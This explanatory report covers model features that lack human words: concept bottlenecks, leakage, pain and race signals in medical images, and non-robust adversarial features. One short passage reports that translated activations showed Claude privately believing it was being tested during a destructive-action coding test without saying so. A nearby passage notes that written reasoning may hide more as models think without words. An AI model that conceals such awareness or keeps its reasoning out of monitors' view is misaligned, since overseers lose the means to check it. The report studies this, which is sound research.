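# What happens to useful model features that have no human word

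## What is a useful feature that has no human word?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. From thousands of bird photographs labelled by species, it learns its own way of telling a crow from a raven, without being told what to look for. Much of what it picks up matches things people already talk about, such as wing colour or beak shape, but some of it may match nothing in the language. This becomes a practical problem when people want to understand the network by having it reason through human concepts, or at least report in human language what is going on inside it, because a useful feature without a word has no obvious place in either arrangement.

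Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Lindsey (2026) warned that this method may catch less as models grow more capable, because they do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

### Features and activations

At each point in its computation, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. When a phone's photo app picks out pictures of the family dog, its network computes a series of activations for each picture, and some of the numbers in them depend on how floppy the dog's ears are. Floppy ears are then a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents internally and can use in its output.

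In language models, a feature rarely corresponds to a single number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. A direction is a pattern across the whole list of numbers, and it can be present weakly or strongly. In one famous example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Directions do not come with labels, so someone has to find them and then say what they stand for, and there may be no word for it.

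Researchers do not agree on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. "Any function of the input" seems too broad, since it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A property that people can understand" seems too strict, because if AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, discovered an important chemical structure, chemists might not understand it at first. Elhage and colleagues settle loosely on properties for which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of the network), and they admit that this is slightly circular. An Alignment Forum post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, adds a definition that many researchers give when asked, the basic operations of the algorithm that a network implements, and objects that there may be no unique clean algorithm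 to find. This report needs to reject only the understandability definition, which would rule out any feature that nobody can put into words.

### Two ways of tying a model to words

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Similarly, an estate agent might visit a house and fill in a form with the number of bedrooms, whether there is a garden and the distance to the station, and a colleague might then set the price from the form alone. The boxes on the form correspond to the model's vocabulary, the set of named concepts it may use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that grades the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray, using ten concepts of the kind radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone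 spur is only a flaw in the image can intervene by changing that concept's value by hand, and then see how the grade changes.

Koh and colleagues trained the second half of the model on the true concept values, on the first half's predictions, or jointly with the first half on a weighted sum of the concept error and the answer error. In joint training, the answer error also changes the concept values, so they can come to carry information about an unnamed feature.

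A language-supervised model is less closely tied to words. It learns to represent images by matching them to text, typically captions from the web. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A photo captioned "our dog on the beach" teaches such a model something about dogs and beaches. The caption leaves out the angle of the light and the state of the tide, but both are visible in the photo, and the matching task doesn't prevent the model from representing them.

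### Four situations under one phrase

An unnamed feature is one that the supplied vocabulary does not cover. Often a word for it exists but was left off the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles using a vocabulary without the concept "scales". Such omissions happen because labelling every picture for one more concept costs money, and the people who draw up the list cannot foresee every task. Adding the concept and labelling the data fixes the problem.

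Other concepts can be described in English but have no English word. One is the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, gloss as warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. An English speaker can recognise a *gezellig* café once somebody has explained the idea, so an English list of concepts could include it by using a sentence in place of the Dutch word. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept might have some description, and much of their case for new words is that repeating the description is a nuisance.

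However, a description is useful only if someone can recognise the feature from it. A network's calculations specify each of its features exactly, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that having these calculations is not the same as understanding the network. The usual evidence for features that people cannot recognise comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in a way that looks meaningless to people but changes the model's answer. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) takes them to show that models rely on features that people do not use, and leaves open whether people could understand those features even in principle. But people may be able to recognise a feature they do not use. The same paper mentions the typical texture of a sweater, which predicts sweaters very well. People ignore this texture, probably because other cues are easier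 to see from a distance, but anyone could learn to look for it.

Features can also leave this group. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised strong players with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflects a general concept people have yet to work out. By their account, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. Better model design may also make features easier to understand. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If that is right, much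 of what looked alien came from an awkward design and weak tools. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a neuron that seems easy to interpret may still respond to something more specific than the label people give it.

In grammar, by contrast, a feature can have a human word that the model does not report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments with a tool that lists the words an activation makes a Claude model more likely to say, now or later. When researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for the past tense, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared on the list. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. They also split the internal representations of various concepts into a part that the tool could express and a remainder. The expressible part held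 a median of only 6–7% of the variance (the variation in the numbers that encode the concept), yet the model relied almost entirely on that part to name the concept. The tool finds only concepts that fit a single word or word fragment, so the reportable share could be somewhat larger.

### How much a vocabulary misses

Deciding which of these situations one is in takes judgement about people and languages. How much a given vocabulary misses has an exact definition. Write X for the input, Y for the target (the answer the model should give) and C for the true values of all the named concepts. The out-of-vocabulary signal is

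I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

where H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the amount that one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for somebody who knows every named concept. H(Y|X,C) is what remains once that person also examines the input itself. The difference is the mutual information between input and answer, given the concepts: how much more one can learn about the answer by looking at the input when the whole form is already filled in.

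If you already know whether an animal has scales, a photograph adds little to help you decide whether it is a reptile, but it is valuable if you don't know. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set of concepts complete when I(X;Y|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds little information about the label Y once the concepts C are known, and argues that real datasets seldom meet this condition. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, likewise treat concepts that do not fully determine the target as typical of real tasks.

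The definition uses true concept values rather than a model's guesses, so its result depends on the task and the vocabulary, not on the model. It therefore cannot detect a feature that a model fails to report. If the vocabulary includes "past tense", there is no gap for that concept, even if a model never mentions it. A gap in bits also does not convert directly into a gap in accuracy. Suppose the named concepts make one diagnosis 80% likely, and seeing the X-ray raises that to 95% in half the cases and lowers it to 65% in the other half. The X-ray adds information, but the best guess never changes, so there is no accuracy gap between an unrestricted model and one restricted to the vocabulary.

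### Suppressed, hidden or moved

Suppose every input has two independent yes-or-no features, A and B, each present half the time. The target is one of four classes, one for each combination of A and B, and only A has a name. Because the four classes are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty about the target. Knowing A removes one bit, and the remaining bit, which B supplies, is the out-of-vocabulary signal.

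| A | B | Class | Hard value for A | Soft score for A | Extra unnamed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| yes | no | 2 | yes | 0.7 | no |
| no | yes | 3 | no | 0.3 | yes |
| no | no | 4 | no | 0.1 | no |

A hard bottleneck passes on only yes or no for each concept. If A is the only concept, the second half of the model can narrow the class to, say, 1 or 2, but has to guess between them. The bottleneck has suppressed B, so only one of the two bits gets through and accuracy is at most 50%. Better training would not help, because a single yes-or-no value cannot distinguish four classes.

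A soft bottleneck passes on a continuous score, here a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that A is present. Suppose the model gives the scores in the table. Under the usual check, which counts scores above 0.5 as yes, A is correct every time. But all four scores differ, so the second half of the model can use them to identify the class. Accuracy returns to 100% because the score for A now also contains information about B. It is as if the estate agent ticked the garden box more firmly whenever the house had a fine view. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's predicted score contains information that the concept's true value does not. As Almudévar and colleagues explain, standard training requires the concept to be recoverable from its score but doesn't limit what else the score contains. Even tiny differences can be enough. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 would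 separate classes 1 and 2 as surely as 0.9 and 0.7 do, and would look like two confident readings of A.

The designer can instead add an unnamed unit to carry B. Accuracy is 100% again, and the value for A can stay a clean yes or no. B now goes through a side channel, an extra path from input to answer that carries no named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga built a real model of this kind to identify bird species using 22 named concepts. With 500 extra unnamed units, and trained so that corrections to the named concepts still worked, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model that had no such units and very little leakage.

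An intervention can show whether B is stored in the score for A or in a unit of its own. Accuracy alone cannot, since both arrangements give 100%. Suppose an input has A but not B, and the model misreads it as having neither, with a score of 0.1. A user corrects A to "yes". No single value of a soft score means yes, so the usual practice, as Almudévar and colleagues describe it, is to set the score to the 95th percentile of its observed values, which here is 0.9. The model then wrongly answers class 1, because the correction has overwritten the information about B. If B has its own unit, the same correction yields class 2, the right answer.

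### On the path or beside it

In the A-and-B example, the named concept is an on-path bottleneck, meaning that the computation runs through it between the input and the answer. Information that gets neither through nor around it cannot affect the result. A read-out describes the computation without changing it. If the estate agent names a price on the doorstep and fills in the form afterwards for the files, the form is a read-out, and a sea view can raise the price without appearing on the form.

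Editing the predicted concepts shows whether a network computes its answer from them. Koh and colleagues mention networks that predict the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input. In such a network, changing a predicted concept does not change the answer.

Tools that turn activations into English are also read-outs, although their names can mislead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of a language model. One stays frozen and supplies an activation, another turns that activation into text, and a third tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the term "natural language bottleneck" for a point where information must take the form of ordinary text. The text is a bottleneck for the reconstruction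 but not for the frozen model, which keeps computing with its original numbers. If the text omits a feature, the reconstruction gets worse but the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Such a tool can recover information that the model's own words leave out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translated activations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude thought it was being tested, though it never said so. But Anthropic also found that the translations sometimes contain made-up details that are not in the input.

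A model's written reasoning is partly a read-out and partly computation, since every word comes from activations that the text does not show, but the model also reads its earlier words as it continues. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. The more of the work a model can do without writing it out, the closer its written reasoning comes to being only a read-out.

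A read-out can fail to show a feature, but it cannot directly suppress one. However, if developers penalise a model during training for what a read-out shows, the penalty changes the model itself. The feature may then disappear from the computation, or the model may keep using it in a form that the read-out misses.

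## Is there evidence that such features exist and help prediction?

The A-and-B example assumed that B was useful. To find a real feature like B, researchers have to show that a model predicts better than the named concepts alone allow. They then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the model measuring a named concept more precisely than people did.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

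Doctors usually judge knee osteoarthritis by giving an X-ray a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. The grade doesn't predict pain well. Some people feel little pain despite badly damaged knees, while others feel a lot even though their knees look healthy. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or something else outside the knee might make their pain worse, or their knees might show damage that the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, doesn't capture.

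In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tested the second possibility by training a network to predict pain directly from the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, who had rated their pain on a 100-point scale. They then tried it on 1,295 other patients, among whom Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than everyone else's. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this difference to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the difference between income groups (32% against 16%) and between education groups (30% against 8%).

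A finer scale than the five grades does not fully explain the network's advantage. When the team sorted its predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the grades, they still explained 15% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grade. Giving new weights to signs that radiologists already know does not seem to explain the advantage either. Radiologists had scored the knees for 18 further features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Together with the grade, these explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but when the team held all of them fixed, the link between prediction and pain was as strong as before. The X-ray therefore still helped to predict pain after the radiologists' scores were taken into account, which is a rough test for out-of-vocabulary signal.

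However, radiologists had scored most of the 18 features only in patients who showed osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. A faint bone spur in one of the unscored patients therefore counted as no spur. Some of the extra signal may come from signs that have had names for decades. The adjustment also added up the separate effects of the scores, so it could have missed combinations of known signs that cause more pain than the sum of their effects.

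The team could not say which features the network uses. They covered parts of an X-ray one at a time and found that the prediction depended mostly on the joint space and the area around it, where a doctor would look. Specialists could therefore plausibly learn to see and describe the feature, which may lack only a name. The network may also be using several features. Even the uncut predictions leave most of the variation in pain unexplained, accounting for only 16% of it.

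### Race in medical images

A less welcome explanation for the knee result is that the network might recognise that a patient is Black and predict more pain for that reason. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and measured success by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

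The knee team had checked for this. Their network's predictions remained informative among patients of the same race, income group and education group. They also trained a network on data without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The team attributes the increase to the more varied training data, though this comparison alone doesn't rule out that recognising race contributed to it.

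Gichoya and colleagues tested the likely candidates for what the networks use. If a candidate explains the result, a model given only that candidate should do well, and a network without it should do badly.

| Candidate | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
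| Disease | Use only X-rays on which doctors found nothing | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

None of the candidates fits. The information was also spread across the image, since a network that saw only one ninth of an X-ray usually did almost as well as one that saw the whole. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also kept their performance. Gichoya and colleagues then filtered out the broad light and dark areas of the X-rays, leaving only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The network could still predict race from it.

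When they trained a network on data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with their other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain part of the drop, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest. Testing candidates by their labels also has a general weakness. Body-mass index is one number, and an X-ray contains far more information about a person's build. A low score for the index shows that the index is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a role for build.

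Later work has found partial explanations. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews several, including the position in which the patient was X-rayed, which appears to be a major contributor. Another study it cites identified race from the brightness histogram alone, which counts how many pixels have each shade of grey, regardless of their position. The histogram can hardly be the whole explanation, since networks also succeeded on images with the broad light and dark areas removed. The effect was much weaker in ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex well across hospitals, but not race. Any success with race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

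The word "race" names what the network predicts, but only some of the cues it uses are known to have names. Patient position and image brightness are ordinary concepts that nobody would think to put on a list of medical findings, so they belong with the missing "scales" in the reptile example. The remaining cues could be many small differences of the same ordinary sort, or something that people cannot recognise at all. These experiments do not show which.

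They also leave open whether a network trained to detect disease would use these cues. Gichoya and colleagues suspect it would, because other researchers had already found that diagnostic models make more errors for some racial groups. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* also reports that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. If so, medical training added little or nothing to the racial information they encoded.

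### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to features that predict well but mean nothing to people. They start from a definition. Suppose there are two classes, which y marks as +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in the image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

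E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E stands for the average over all images. In other words, the feature tends to be strong in one class and weak in the other. Now let an opponent add a small change δ to every image, choosing the change that does the most damage. The feature is robust if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where the minimum is over all the changes the opponent may make. Floppy ears pass both tests, because no invisible change to a photo will straighten them. A very faint pattern in the fur might pass only the first. It could be more common in dogs than in cats, and yet a tiny change to each pixel could erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

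To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and proceeded as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the normal pictures.
2. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked a wrong class for it, say frog.
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "frog". To a person, the picture still showed a dog.
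4. They relabelled the picture "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on normal, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

A person who learned from this training set would learn nonsense, but the new classifier did much better. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

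| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. Every altered dog picture in that training set had the label "frog", so the visible features of dogs always went with that label. A classifier that relied on those features would call normal dogs frogs and score close to zero. Only the small change to the pixels linked the altered dogs to real frogs. Since the new classifier often recognised real frogs, that change must have contained something that real frog pictures also contain.

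### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, each with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the pixel changes also slightly strengthened recognisable features by training a simple classifier that could use only features he had proved to be robust. It reached 23.5% on the set with randomly picked labels, so recognisable features explain part of the 63.3% result. On the set with fixed labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so they do not explain the 43.7% result.

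Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built altered pictures that fooled one classifier but not others trained for the same task. A new classifier trained on them scored under 3% on normal pictures, compared with 24–33% for pictures altered in the usual way. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single model and contain nothing useful. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this, since they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist. Nakkiran's result also makes their own successful training set more convincing, because it shows that wrong labels produced by a model are not enough on their own to train a classifier that works on normal pictures.

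The reply most relevant to the question of names is *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019). Without altering any pictures, Wallace trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new classifier trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on normal pictures. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on what the first classifier had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and gave the example of a classifier that uses green backgrounds to identify frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and the next classifier learns from this to associate green with frogs, which is often right. Anyone can see and name a green background, so successful learning from absurd-looking labels doesn't prove that the feature behind them is beyond human recognition. In the original experiment, that conclusion depends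 on the pixel changes being too small to see.

The definition also leaves the question open, because it covers only how a feature reacts to small changes, not whether people can recognise it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that mixing a recognisable, robust feature with useless noise can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The fixed-label experiment rules out this case, since the attack would flip only the noise and leave the recognisable part attached to the wrong label. But Goh concluded that the field still lacked a definition that separates such mixtures from other useful, non-robust features.

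People may also recognise more than one would expect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did well above chance on most of the images. But success with images whose oddities are visible may not carry over to changes that nobody can see.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested these features in models that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts, and found them of little use there. They regard the features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, successfully repeated the relabelling experiment. They then tried to tell useful features from Nakkiran's quirks by checking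 whether an altered picture also fooled copies of the model trained from different random starting values. The weakest attacks often exploited quirks, while stronger ones mostly changed features that all the copies used.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes an explanation based on superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the directions that represent them overlap. In the paper's small test model, 100 features share 20 numbers. An opponent can nudge many features a little, and because each overlaps slightly with "frog", the nudges add up to a strong "frog" signal. The change looks like noise because it mixes many unrelated features. On this account, the new classifier learns from relabelled pictures because the mixture contains pieces of features that are useful on normal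 pictures. Each feature in the mixture might then have an ordinary name, and only the mixture would look alien, which would change how one sorts these features.

Gorton and Lewis could raise or lower the overlap in the small model, which made it easier or harder to fool. They could not control the overlap in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and had only indirect signs that models trained to resist attacks have less of it. For now, non-robust features are the strongest candidates for features that people cannot recognise, but they could still be blends of recognisable ones.

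### Useful, but for what?

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained on the altered pictures reached 59% accuracy on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. However, they picked the wrong labels at random, and Goh found that recognisable features leak through in that version of the experiment.

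Their second experiment avoids that problem. They used adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when an image has been altered to fool it, and so discourages it from using fragile features. Accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on tissue samples and from 83% to 73% on retinal scans. Some of this loss may come from the training method itself, which is known to be difficult. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained models did better, with accuracies of 46% and 61% compared with 25% and 28% for the ordinary models. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so the exact figures may not apply in a hospital, but a clinic that replaced its scanner could still lose the whole benefit of such features.

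Many shortcuts have names. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner, ink marks that surgeons leave on skin, and chest drains in X-rays. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain predicts that diagnosis very well in hospital records, but it doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. Once developers know about the drain, they can mask it in the images or test the model on patients without one.

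The knee signal may be the opposite case, an unnamed feature that doctors ought to use. In the knee team's simulation, replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. It is not known whether those patients would benefit, and it would be easier to find out if someone could identify the feature the network used.

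The cues for race are harder to deal with because developers may want to remove them but don't know where they are. Gichoya and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, added noise, filtered them and masked parts of them, but the networks could still predict race after any reasonable amount of these changes. They concluded that it may be impossible to make a medical imaging model "colour-blind" by deleting the relevant features, and recommended checking the model's results separately for each racial group.

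## How much accuracy is lost when a model must use only named concepts?

The networks that predicted pain and race could use anything in the image. To measure how much accuracy is lost without that freedom, researchers train a second model that must make its predictions from named concepts, and subtract its accuracy from that of the unrestricted model. In recent work this gap is often only a few percentage points. A small gap is not enough to show that words cover nearly everything useful, because the gap also depends on how well the model recognises the concepts, what kind of classifier uses the concept scores, and whether those scores contain information beyond the named concepts.

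### Birds and knees

Early bottleneck models, including two from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, and named concepts got a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged this with two tasks. The first used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as black wings. The second was the knee task, with 36,369 examples and ten concepts.

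A bottleneck is independent if its second half was trained on the true concept values, sequential if it was trained on the first half's predictions, and joint if both halves were trained together. The knee column gives the root mean square error, an average that gives large errors more weight.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
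| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts on the side | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On birds, the independent and sequential bottlenecks trail the ordinary network by 6.5 and 6.8 points, while the joint bottleneck trails it by only 2.4. The network in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison, because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to base its predictions on the concepts. The joint bottleneck trails that network by 3.7 points.

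A model restricted to named concepts loses no accuracy when grading knee X-rays. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the target, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The concepts therefore nearly determine the grade, and an unnamed feature can add little. A target such as the patient's pain, which the grade predicts poorly, would have been a harder test.

The bird result has a different weakness. The concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues smoothed them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. Each species therefore has one fixed list of concepts, and a model that recognises the species by any means can produce the list without detecting each concept in the image.

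Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the smoothed labels with the original ones, which describe each photograph separately. The two sets agree for only about 82% of the pairs of picture and concept. Bottleneck models match the smoothed labels about 95% of the time, so they must often predict what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of view. Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers only on the original labels. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used bottleneck models identify more than 70%. A single paid annotator labelled each picture, so labelling mistakes explain some of the difference, and photographs also show shades of colour that yes-or-no labels omit. Even so, the 112 concepts are very unlikely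 to account for all of the bottleneck models' accuracy.

### Vocabularies written by language models

Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, so many developers now have a language model write the list of concepts. The best-known design is the label-free bottleneck, from 2023.

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, lists visual features for each class.
2. CLIP scores how well each phrase matches each training picture.
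3. A linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from the activations of an ordinary image network. A linear layer computes weighted sums, so each concept's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.
4. A second linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

A similar method, LaBo, selects a subset of the phrases and uses CLIP's scores directly. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, objected that the scores often do not fit the picture and that some phrases, such as "loud music", describe nothing visible. Their method uses an object detector to draw a box around each feature in the training pictures, and drops any phrase the detector never finds.

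The broadest recent comparison is *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested bottlenecks on eight datasets with the same CLIP image network. The unrestricted model was a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the class directly from the activations. The table gives the accuracy gap in points between the probe and four of the bottlenecks, and a negative number means that the bottleneck beat the probe. PS-CBM is another label-free method, and EA-CBM is the method the paper proposes.

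| Dataset | Linear probe | Label-free | PS-CBM | Sequential | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 85.5% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 | −2.9 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 95.0% | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| MonuMAI (architecture) | 88.2% | 15.6 | 4.3 | 6.8 | −3.9 |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 78.8% | 59.0 | −1.6 | 14.7 | −15.9 |
| CUB (birds) | 84.4% | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | −1.6 |
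| CelebA (faces) | 39.1% | 5.5 | −3.3 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| Flower102 | 99.4% | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Food101 | 93.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A restriction cannot add information, so something else must explain the negative numbers. EA-CBM also retrains the last block of the image network and learns from concept labels, and on six of the datasets it learns from marked regions that show where each concept appears. The probe gets none of this extra training. When Yan and colleagues froze the image network, EA-CBM's accuracy on CUB fell to 75.5%, which took it from 1.6 points ahead of the probe to 8.9 points behind. On FunnyBirds, where EA-CBM's lead is largest, the classes are combinations of the parts that the concepts name, so the vocabulary defines the answer even more directly than it does for knees.

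The accuracy gap also depends on the model that scores how well phrases match pictures. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) changed only this model, keeping the phrases and the image network the same, and tested on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. The gap ranged from 1.2 points with SigLIP to 5.7 with SAIL. With SigLIP and a stronger image network, it shrank to 0.4. Since the vocabulary never changed, missing words cannot explain these differences.

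A longer list of named concepts usually improves accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) compares the label-free method with the original image networks and with its own method, which uses unnamed concepts. These concepts are directions in a network's activations, chosen so that the activations can be reconstructed from them.

| Dataset | Original network | Label-free (number of phrases) | Unnamed directions (number) |
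|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 78.1% (4,521) | 79.6% (3,000) |
| CUB | 76.7% | 74.4% (212) | 74.6% (200) |
| Places365 (scenes) | 53.7% | 50.7% (2,008) | 51.9% (1,825) |

Dropping the words closed about half of the gap on ImageNet but hardly any of it on birds. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring phrases.

A model may need far fewer concepts when they come from the network itself. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) found that accuracy almost levelled off at 300 concepts, however many classes there were, and that 50 gave reasonable results. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that matched an unrestricted model's accuracy on five of six datasets, with 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same discovered features. The exception was a skin-lesion dataset, which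 needed many more concepts. Lists of phrases, by contrast, need thousands, possibly because the final layer uses the phrases as many separate measurements, so that their number matters more than their meanings.

### Replacing the words with nonsense

Replacing named concepts with meaningless words can test how much their meaning contributes to accuracy. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this with CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class. Earlier researchers had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape" after "a photo of a waffle". Roth and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" or strings of random characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with the real descriptions and 58.57% with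 the random ones. Most of the benefit apparently came from averaging over many versions of the sentence.

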